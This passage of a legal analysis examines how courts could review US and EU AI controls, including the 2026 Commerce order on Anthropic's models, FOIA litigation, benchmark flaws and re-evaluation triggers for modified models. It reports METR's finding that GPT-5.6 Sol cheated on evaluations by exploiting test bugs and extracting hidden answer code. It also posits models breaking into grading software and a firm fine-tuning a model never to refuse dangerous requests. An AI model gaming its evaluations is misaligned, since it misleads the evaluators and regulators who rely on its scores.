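The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic would easily have met the first requirement for a court to hear a challenge. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company received the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026. Commerce required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Officials acted after reports of a weakness in the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

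Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issues a public rule, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

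The letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Commerce had cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

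Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second provision concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

The larger dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The regulations treat "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests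 that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export of this kind, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. But soon after the order, Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible".

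On 26 June, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

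Commerce never published a standard, so Anthropic had no equivalent of the detention policy in *Lumba* to hold the government to, and other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have published a temporary classification for models of concern, which would have let all developers see which models were covered.

### The request to OpenAI

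OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol although no public order required it. The company announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners", as quoted by Mayer Brown. It called this a short-term step towards a broader release. Protect Democracy alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit the release.

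A government request is hard to challenge in court. It creates no legal duty, so it probably fails the *Bennett* test, and the company with the clearest injury agreed to it. A customer left off the partner list would have to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI, kept it from getting the model. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such material. OpenAI could likewise have had its own reasons for a gradual release.

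The customer's best precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. The state said the distributors were free to ignore the lists. The Supreme Court looked at how the system worked in practice and ruled for the publishers, even though the commission had never written to them. A GPT-5.6 customer could argue that OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor. The customer would still need evidence that officials had linked that shutdown to OpenAI, and would have to frame access to a model as a free speech issue.

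### The export-control exemption

The June order had clear legal consequences, but Congress has ruled out the usual way of challenging it. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act are not subject to sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which include the notice-and-comment procedure (section 553) and judicial review (sections 701 to 706). Commerce can therefore impose a control without a comment period, and a company cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the control was arbitrary or unexplained. The doctrines that helped McLouth and the corn plaintiffs are of little use here.

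The list omits section 552, so the duty to publish still applies. Agencies must publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, and they cannot use an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of it. They must also release records on request unless an exemption applies. The duty to publish would not have helped Anthropic, because a letter to one company is not a general rule and the company had actual notice. It matters more if Commerce has general criteria for deciding which models need a licence or who counts as a trusted partner, because Commerce would have to publish them or justify keeping them secret. However, the export statute separately protects information in licence applications.

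Section 4817 also has its own comment requirement. Agencies must first identify the emerging technologies that are essential to national security, through a process that includes a notice and comment period. Commerce can then control "technology identified" in this way, and Congress expressly allowed it to do so by informing a person that a licence is required. A private letter is therefore permitted, but only after public comment. In 2018 Commerce asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including artificial intelligence. That request sought views on what to identify, so it is doubtful that it covers access to a finished model eight years later. The government could try to avoid the problem by relying on section 744.22 alone, which has no such requirement.

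A developer that proved Commerce had skipped this step would still need a way into court, because section 4821 removes the usual one.

### Claims that remain

A court can stop an official who acts beyond any legal power, even if no statute provides for review. But the Supreme Court made a challenge on this ground very hard to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The Commission had licensed a private site in West Texas for spent nuclear fuel. Texas and a landowner objected, but they could not use the ordinary review statute because they had not been parties to the licensing case. The Court held that they could not avoid that restriction by claiming that the Commission lacked the power to issue the license. Such a claim requires that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute, so a misreading of the law is not enough.

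The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar test to export controls. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had cut off a textile company in China from American goods, accusing it of using forced labour. The company argued that the export statute did not cover human rights. The court accepted that section 4821 ruled out ordinary review, and found that the company was unlikely to meet the stricter test.

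The argument that access to a model is not an export would probably fail for the same reason. It may well be the better reading, but the regulations do not expressly forbid Commerce to treat access as a release. A stronger claim rests on section 4817(b)(4), under which Commerce "may not control" certain technology under that section. The provision refers to an exception in the sanctions law for information and informational materials, such as publications and films. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on the same exception when he blocked restrictions on TikTok. Commerce would answer that Congress wrote the exception to protect books and news, and that a model able to find security holes is a tool. No court has decided whether such a model is informational material or a tool.

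Section 4821 is less likely to bar free-speech claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though ordinary review was unavailable, because Congress must be clear if it means to bar such claims. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code, but that does not settle how much protection a model's answers deserve. Courts also give national security heavy weight against free-speech claims. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that free-speech protections applied and still upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it.

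Anthropic has had some success with a different free-speech argument, that the government punished it for its views. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026, a California federal judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided D.C. Circuit panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

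Just Security noted that this history led some observers to suspect the June order was also retaliation. That suspicion would not be enough in court. The government can point to the reported weakness as an ordinary reason for the order, and lifting the controls after 18 days fits that explanation reasonably well.

The fair-notice argument that won Fox its second case would not have helped Anthropic, because Commerce did not fine it for conduct before the letter. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is a better precedent for Anthropic. A company owned by two Chinese nationals had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company could bring a due-process claim because the government had taken its property without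 showing it the unclassified evidence or letting it respond.

A developer could use *Ralls* to demand the unclassified reasons for an order and a chance to answer them, but it could not expect to see a classified benchmark. It would have to show that the order deprived it of property, and the government could argue that an emergency justified acting first and explaining later. Even if the developer won completely, Commerce could issue the same order again after following a fairer procedure.

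### The Legion and Protect Democracy lawsuits

Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for lawyers, was the first to test some of these claims. Its programmers included Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to Fable 5 on the day of the order. On 23 June it filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order. The company had a good argument for standing because it claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

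Anthropic did not join the case and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Its reaction is understandable, since it needed Commerce's agreement to restore its products. The business with the most at stake may be the least likely to sue because it depends on the department in this way.

Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court never decided whether access to a model is an export. Legion might have been able to continue the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List after he sued, then argued that his removal ended the case. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for similar reasons. Commerce had expressly kept the power to restore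 its controls. But Legion had regained access to the model and could not recover lost sales under the Administrative Procedure Act, so it had little reason to continue the suit.

The suit that Protect Democracy filed on 1 September avoids most of the hurdles. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone whose request an agency refuses sue without proving further injury or final action, and the agency must then justify each refusal. The group asked for speed, arguing that each new model passes through the framework before the public can learn the framework's terms. Its proposed order would have required release of the documents by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). Legion's chief executive supplied a declaration in support.

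The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four categories of records, according to Bot Mutiny. The government still withheld everything it found.

Some of the government's reasons for withholding records look weak. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, and according to the complaint, a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only through a special procedure. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that the exemption for internal deliberations does not protect a policy the agency has adopted, and the White House has called the framework final and shown it to companies. The government has a better case for withholding the trusted-partner messages, which it says derive from confidential customer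 lists. Judges also tend to defer to officials who swear that disclosure would harm national security.

If Protect Democracy wins, it will get documents but no ruling on whether the framework is lawful. Those documents could still make a second lawsuit possible because, according to the complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The classified benchmark would stay secret either way, because the group has not asked for it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, contrasts this with drug approvals and environmental permits, where courts can eventually examine the criteria and the record.

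### Direct and indirect challenges in the European Union

EU courts are also reluctant to hear direct challenges to guidance, but they allow indirect ones. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask them to annul an act meant to have legal effects on others, but not a recommendation or opinion. The company must normally sue within two months and show that the act concerns it directly and, in many cases, individually.

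The Court of Justice applied the exclusion firmly in *Belgium v. Commission* (2018). The Commission had recommended ways for member states to protect people who gamble online. Belgium argued that the document was a disguised attempt to harmonise gambling law. The Court examined the recommendation's wording, content and purpose, found that the Commission had not intended it to bind anyone, and held the challenge inadmissible. One of the Court's advisers had urged it to accept that recommendations can put real pressure on states.

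A court can still judge a measure by its substance rather than its label. In *France v. Commission* (1997), the Court annulled a communication on pension funds because it imposed new obligations, although the Commission had described it as an explanation of existing law. The judges' reasoning resembles Posner's in the case of the eight-foot fence.

The indirect route begins in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret an EU act or rule on its validity. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand disease that two Commission recommendations covered but Belgium's list of occupational diseases did not. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable right, but that national judges must take them into account when interpreting related law.

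In *FBF v. ACPR* (2021), a French banking federation challenged the French regulator's announcement that it would follow European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks design products for consumers. France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The Court of Justice held that the federation could not have challenged them directly under Article 263, since they were not binding, but that it could review their validity because the French court had asked. It then upheld them. A non-binding document that cannot be challenged directly can therefore still be found invalid if the body that issued it exceeded its powers.

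The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models would probably fail the Article 263 test as well. The Commission describes them as non-binding. A developer could try to show, as France did in its case, that a passage adds a duty not found in the legislation it interprets, but the two-month period for bringing that claim directly ended in autumn 2025.

The route in *FBF* is also limited, because the Commission itself supervises these models and there will usually be no national regulator whose announcement a company can contest. The guidelines might still come up in a national court in a private dispute, for example if two companies disagreed about which of them was the provider of a modified model. Under *Grimaldi*, the court would have to consider the Commission's reading, and it could ask the Court of Justice whether that reading was right.

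A court is more likely to hear a developer's challenge after the Commission acts. If the Commission fines the developer or restricts its model, the developer can challenge that decision under Article 263 and argue in the same case that the guidelines behind it are unlawful. Companies in the heating-pipe cartel were allowed to challenge the Commission's fining guidelines this way, although they lost. Under the AI Act, the court can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The developer has to wait for a decision and may have to comply with it during the case, but it will have read the guidelines beforehand and will receive written reasons that it can contest.

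## How closely courts examine the technical content of a standard

A developer that gets its case into court still has to show a flaw in the standard. Suppose the agency that can refuse models posing an "unreasonable" risk of cyberattacks replaces its memo with a valid rule containing the 100-task test and the limit of 40. The developer could argue that the statute doesn't allow tests with safeguards switched off, that the tasks don't measure real hacking ability, or that the limit is too strict. A US judge would decide the first point independently but would give the agency considerable leeway on the other two.

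### Legal meaning and scientific judgment

The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The fisheries statute did not specify who should pay in their fishery, and two appeals courts had accepted the agency's reading. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even an unclear statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. He expected them to do this for technical statutes too, because the parties know the subject and the judge can consider the agency's view. That view does not bind the court, though it may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

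Roberts also explained that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review agencies' policy choices and factual findings deferentially, and that Congress can delegate a choice to an agency by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far the delegation extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. The phrase "unreasonable risk" would probably delegate such a choice. A court would decide whether "risk" can refer to a model without its safeguards and leave the agency to decide how to measure the risk.

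Courts defer most to an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could prove this, but the Supreme Court upheld the assumption because the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and used cautious figures elsewhere in its calculations. The Court held that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

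The Court repeated the phrase in *Seven County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the project's environmental report for omitting the effects of separate drilling and refining. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the justices reversed 8–0 because the lower court had not deferred enough. The law firm Fredrikson contrasts this with *Loper Bright*, and Glicksman's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) describes two tendencies of the Court meeting "head on".

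The developer could reply that *Seven County* is weak authority for a pass mark. The environmental statute in that case requires agencies to study a project's effects but doesn't forbid any project, whereas failing the hacking test would keep a model off the market. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests ordinary review should still apply when an agency may have ignored relevant factors or failed to give a reasonable explanation.

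The test for ordinary review comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary, mainly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made and may not ignore "an important aspect of the problem". The Court sent the question back to the agency without deciding which device was best.

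### Review for manifest error in the European Union

EU judges also decide for themselves what a law means, and they review complex technical assessments only for "manifest error". That review can still be quite detailed. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion.

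The litigation over titanium dioxide, a white pigment, is an example. In 2019 the European Commission classified certain powders containing it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Its scientific advisers had relied on a study that found tumours in rats. The tumours would be weak evidence if the rats' lungs had been too full of dust to clear themselves. The advisers calculated how full the lungs were using the density of single particles. But the particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense, so they take up more room. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the advisers had left out this relevant factor. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025, although it found that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review in part of its reasoning.

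EU courts give authorities more room to decide how much risk to accept. In *Pfizer v. Council* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had found the evidence of danger insufficient. The Council could act before scientists had proved the risk, as long as it had a scientific basis for rejecting the committee's advice. If the Commission restricted an AI model for solving 52 tasks, the developer would therefore do better to show that the Commission had overlooked faulty tasks than to argue that 52 was safe enough.

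### The aluminium waste test

The most useful US precedent for challenging a flawed benchmark is the D.C. Circuit's *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998). Aluminium smelters line their electrolytic pots with carbon, which absorbs cyanide, arsenic and fluoride and cracks after four to seven years. EPA banned companies from burying the used lining unless they first treated it to meet numerical limits. For fluoride and toxic metals, a laboratory had to grind up a sample, mix it with a fluid that imitated conditions in a municipal landfill, and measure what dissolved.

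Reynolds Metals, which treated nearly all of this waste, buried it at a site in Arkansas that took no other waste. The buried waste was highly alkaline, and arsenic and fluoride dissolve more easily in alkaline conditions. A municipal landfill would have contained other waste to offset the alkalinity. The treated lining passed the laboratory test, but the liquid draining from the site contained 2,228 milligrams of fluoride per litre, against a limit of 48, and 6.55 milligrams of arsenic, against a limit of 5.

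EPA admitted that the test was "not a good model" for these conditions but continued to require it. Judge Randolph, who later wrote *Appalachian Power*, could not "make sense" of that position. He held that an agency's use of a model is arbitrary if the model bears "no rational relationship" to the reality it is supposed to represent. A model need not fit every case perfectly, and the agency need not justify it for each chemical. But when someone challenges the model, the agency must give a "full analytical defense", and EPA had offered none.

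The same rule would let an AI regulator use an imperfect benchmark. If a developer produced serious evidence that scores did not predict real attacks, the regulator would have to answer that evidence or change the test. It could not keep a test it knew to be wrong just because it was already in the regulation.

The smelters' best evidence appeared after EPA issued the rule, and EPA argued the court should ignore it. The court considered the evidence because EPA had itself reopened the question when the Arkansas data arrived. A developer that finds broken tasks two years after a rulemaking should therefore send the evidence to the agency and ask for an amendment before suing.

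Winning such a case can leave the public without any protection. When the court cancelled the treatment limits for the used lining, it also cancelled the ban on burying it untreated, because Congress had meant the two to operate together. It invited EPA to ask for time to write an interim standard. If a court cancelled the hacking test, every model might likewise have to be let through until the agency had a replacement.

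### The reliability of frontier evaluations

Developers would have plenty of evidence for a similar challenge. The evaluations below have problems that could affect any benchmark a regulator adopted, though the law does not require models to pass these evaluations.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

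METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

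METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a sensible way to reach an overall judgment, but a regulator whose rule sets a fixed limit might not be free to do the same. OpenAI had also supplied the other benchmark scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

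A model's score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 on a set of games whose rules the player must work out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which required it to write its own notes to remember what it had learned, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

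The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort, but at the maximum level the scores were still 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the other. With the standard harness, the score fell to 17.5 per cent at one of the lower levels, while the lowest score with the other harness was 96.7 per cent. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between developers, and the other as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

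OpenAI had made a similar argument in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wanted the higher score because it was advertising ability. If a hacking test had a maximum permitted score of 40, a developer would have reason to defend the standard harness if it gave a lower score. The regulator could answer that criminals will use whatever software works best.

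A benchmark's tasks can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, and hidden tests check the model's solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems (16 per cent of the whole set). Some hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.

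The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the official solution or exact details of certain problems, which suggests this material was in their training data. A score could therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of memorised answers, and it would be hard to tell how far the two errors cancelled out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks), and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). A separate audit of the whole set, described in the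 LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

Frontier models had nevertheless reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, so they must have passed many of the tasks that OpenAI called broken. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

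Under *Columbia Falls*, a court probably wouldn't reject a benchmark just because some tasks were faulty. The regulator would need to know whether the faults raised or lowered the score. If 30 of the 100 hacking tasks were impossible, a model that solved 37 would have solved 53 per cent of the tasks that worked. The regulator could remove the broken tasks or explain how its limit accounted for them, but it should not keep treating 37 per cent as the model's success rate.

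### Measurement and acceptable risk

Evidence can show that a test measures hacking ability badly, but no experiment can prove that a score of 40 is the right limit, because the right limit depends on how many successful attacks people would tolerate in return for a useful model.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court separated evidence of risk from the choice of how much risk is acceptable. The Court struck down OSHA's reduction of the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 because OSHA had not found that the old level created a significant risk. But the leading opinion left it to OSHA to decide, in the first instance, what counts as significant, and allowed it to use cautious assumptions that might overprotect workers.

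An AI regulator could expect similar treatment. It would need evidence that models above some level of ability help attackers, but it could choose a cautious limit. Choosing a limit of 40 rather than 35 is the kind of decision for which *Hoctor* required notice and comment. If the regulator followed that procedure and explained its choice, a court would seldom substitute its own number.

The scoring rule is harder to classify. Reviewers can check a model's records to see whether it broke into the grading software, but whether the break-in should count as a solved task depends on which danger the test is meant to assess. A model that steals the answers to a programming test has shown little about its programming ability. In a hacking test, though, breaking into the grading software may demonstrate the ability that the regulator is worried about.

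### One model under three scoring rules

Suppose a model solves 37 of 100 hacking tasks as intended and fails 55. In the other eight, it breaks into the grading software and copies the answers. The regulator refuses any model that solves more than 40 per cent of them.

| Treatment of the eight tasks | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 37 / 100 | 37% | Passes |
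| Discard | 37 / 92 | 40.2% | Fails |
| Count as successes | 45 / 100 | 45% | Fails |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results follow the same pattern. With any limit between 12 and 70 hours, its point estimate would pass under METR's standard method and fail under the other two.

Suppose the regulator counts the eight tasks as successes and refuses the model. A US court will judge the refusal on the reasons the agency gave at the time, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), so the agency's lawyers can't fill the gaps later. To survive a serious challenge, the agency's record should contain:

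- evidence that scores on the test predict success against real systems, such as trials on a copy of a hospital network;
- the harness, number of attempts, time limit and state of the safeguards, with reasons for each;
- a definition of cheating, the records of the eight break-ins, and proof that the agency chose the scoring rule before it saw the result;
- an audit of the tasks for faulty grading and for answers that might have appeared in training data;
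- the score under all three rules, the sampling error, and an explanation of why counting break-ins as successes fits the danger;
- the reasons for a limit of 40, including the harm expected from models above it and the cost of wrongly refusing a safe one;
- answers to the developer's main objections.

With this record, the agency would probably win even if the judge preferred another rule. It might also win if it had counted the break-ins as failures and approved the model. For example, it could explain that the grading software had a simple mistake that real networks don't have, so exploiting it showed little about the model's skill.

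A refusal letter that gave the score as 45 without mentioning the break-ins would be much easier to challenge in court. The scoring rule decided the outcome, so a court applying *State Farm* could find that the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

### The argument for accepting any reasonable choice

Judge Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit made the classic argument against close technical review in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol. He thought review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable, and wanted courts to focus on whether the agency had used an open and fair procedure. His colleague Judge Leventhal replied that judges had to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the agency had reasoned properly.

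Justice Kagan also stressed expertise in her *Loper Bright* dissent, quoting *Chevron*'s observation that judges "are not experts in the field", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court Chevron ruling hamstrings the executive branch*. She was writing about unclear statutes, and the majority disagreed with her, but her point is stronger for benchmarks. METR's own specialists would not endorse any of their three figures, and a judge with no training in AI is unlikely to choose better among them.

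Close review would also favour wealthy developers. Every large benchmark probably contains some bad tasks, and a company can use its own models to find them, as OpenAI did. If each discovery were enough to cancel a standard, no test would last long. *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a commentary published by the Federalist Society, interprets the ruling as an instruction to lower courts to stop acting like environmental planning agencies. Supporters of deference would say the same reasoning applies to courts reviewing AI evaluations.

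Strict review could even discourage regulators from being honest about uncertainty, because publishing all three scores gives the developer its best evidence for a challenge, while publishing only the most convenient one may make the regulator seem more certain than it is. Judges can counter this by treating disclosure as a point in the agency's favour, as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*.

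These are good reasons to let an agency choose between defensible scoring rules and to leave the limit of 40 in place, but they do not justify the result EPA wanted in *Columbia Falls*. The judges needed no special knowledge of chemistry to see that 2,228 was far above 48, or that EPA had admitted the test did not fit. A judge could just as easily see that a regulator was still using hacking tasks after its own audit had found that they rejected correct answers.

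Cases are difficult when each side has credible experts and neither has a figure as stark as the fluoride reading. A US court will then usually side with the agency, provided the agency has answered the criticism. An agency with few evaluators of its own might be unable to do so, in which case deference would not help it much.

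## Who decides when a modified model must be evaluated again

Even a benchmark that holds up in court measures only the version of the model that was tested. Suppose a developer's model solves 37 of the 100 hacking tasks in January, under a limit of 40. In February the developer trains it further on computer code. In March it gives the model a web browser and a day for each task instead of an hour. In April it relaxes the filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins, which takes no training. By May the product in use is different from the one the evaluator tested. If none of these changes requires a new evaluation, the limit applied for only a few weeks, but if each of them does, the developer must repeat the test before almost every release.

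A developer may therefore care more about the trigger for a new evaluation than about the limit. The trigger also determines which company has to act, because the firm that changes a model is often not the one that built it. A downstream modifier can download a model whose weights are public, train it for its own purposes and sell the result. The European Commission uses a numerical trigger for such firms, while American legislatures have so far preferred the word "substantial".

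### The European Commission's one-third line

Under the AI Act's recitals, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities ...". The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

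Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. A modifier that doesn't know it and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. For a model of a given size, a modification that uses a third of the original compute therefore uses about a third as much data as the original training. The Commission expects a modification this large to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

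A developer that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models, including evaluation. Its documentation only has to cover the modification, but the guidelines don't limit its duty to evaluate in the same way. The developer could hardly test any hacking ability the model had gained without testing the whole model.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. This leaves only a limited loophole, because the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce its risks continuously for as long as the model exists. But the rule helps providers of models released before August 2025, because the Commission applies their August 2027 compliance deadline to the model's whole lifecycle.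 A provider could give such a model heavy further training in 2026 and keep the later deadline.

Providers that have signed the Code of Practice have a more specific duty. A signatory writes a Model Report explaining why its model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power when the model is used. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

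Under the Code, each of the changes in February, March and April, even the relaxed filter, could require a new assessment. The signatory first decides which changes are material, but the AI Office receives the report and can question it. A downstream firm below the one-third threshold has no such duty, because it isn't a provider.

The European Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience. In May 2026, its download page still offered only the July 2025 version.

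### A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold for a downstream modifier is then a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Three firms modify the model. Alder retrains it on a large collection of scientific data, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Birch does the same with more data and uses 2.5 × 10²⁵. Cedar wants a model that never refuses, so it fine-tunes on 10 million tokens of examples in which the model answers dangerous requests. That takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

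| Firm | Share of original compute | Original compute known (line at 2 × 10²⁵) | Original compute unknown (line at 3.3 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
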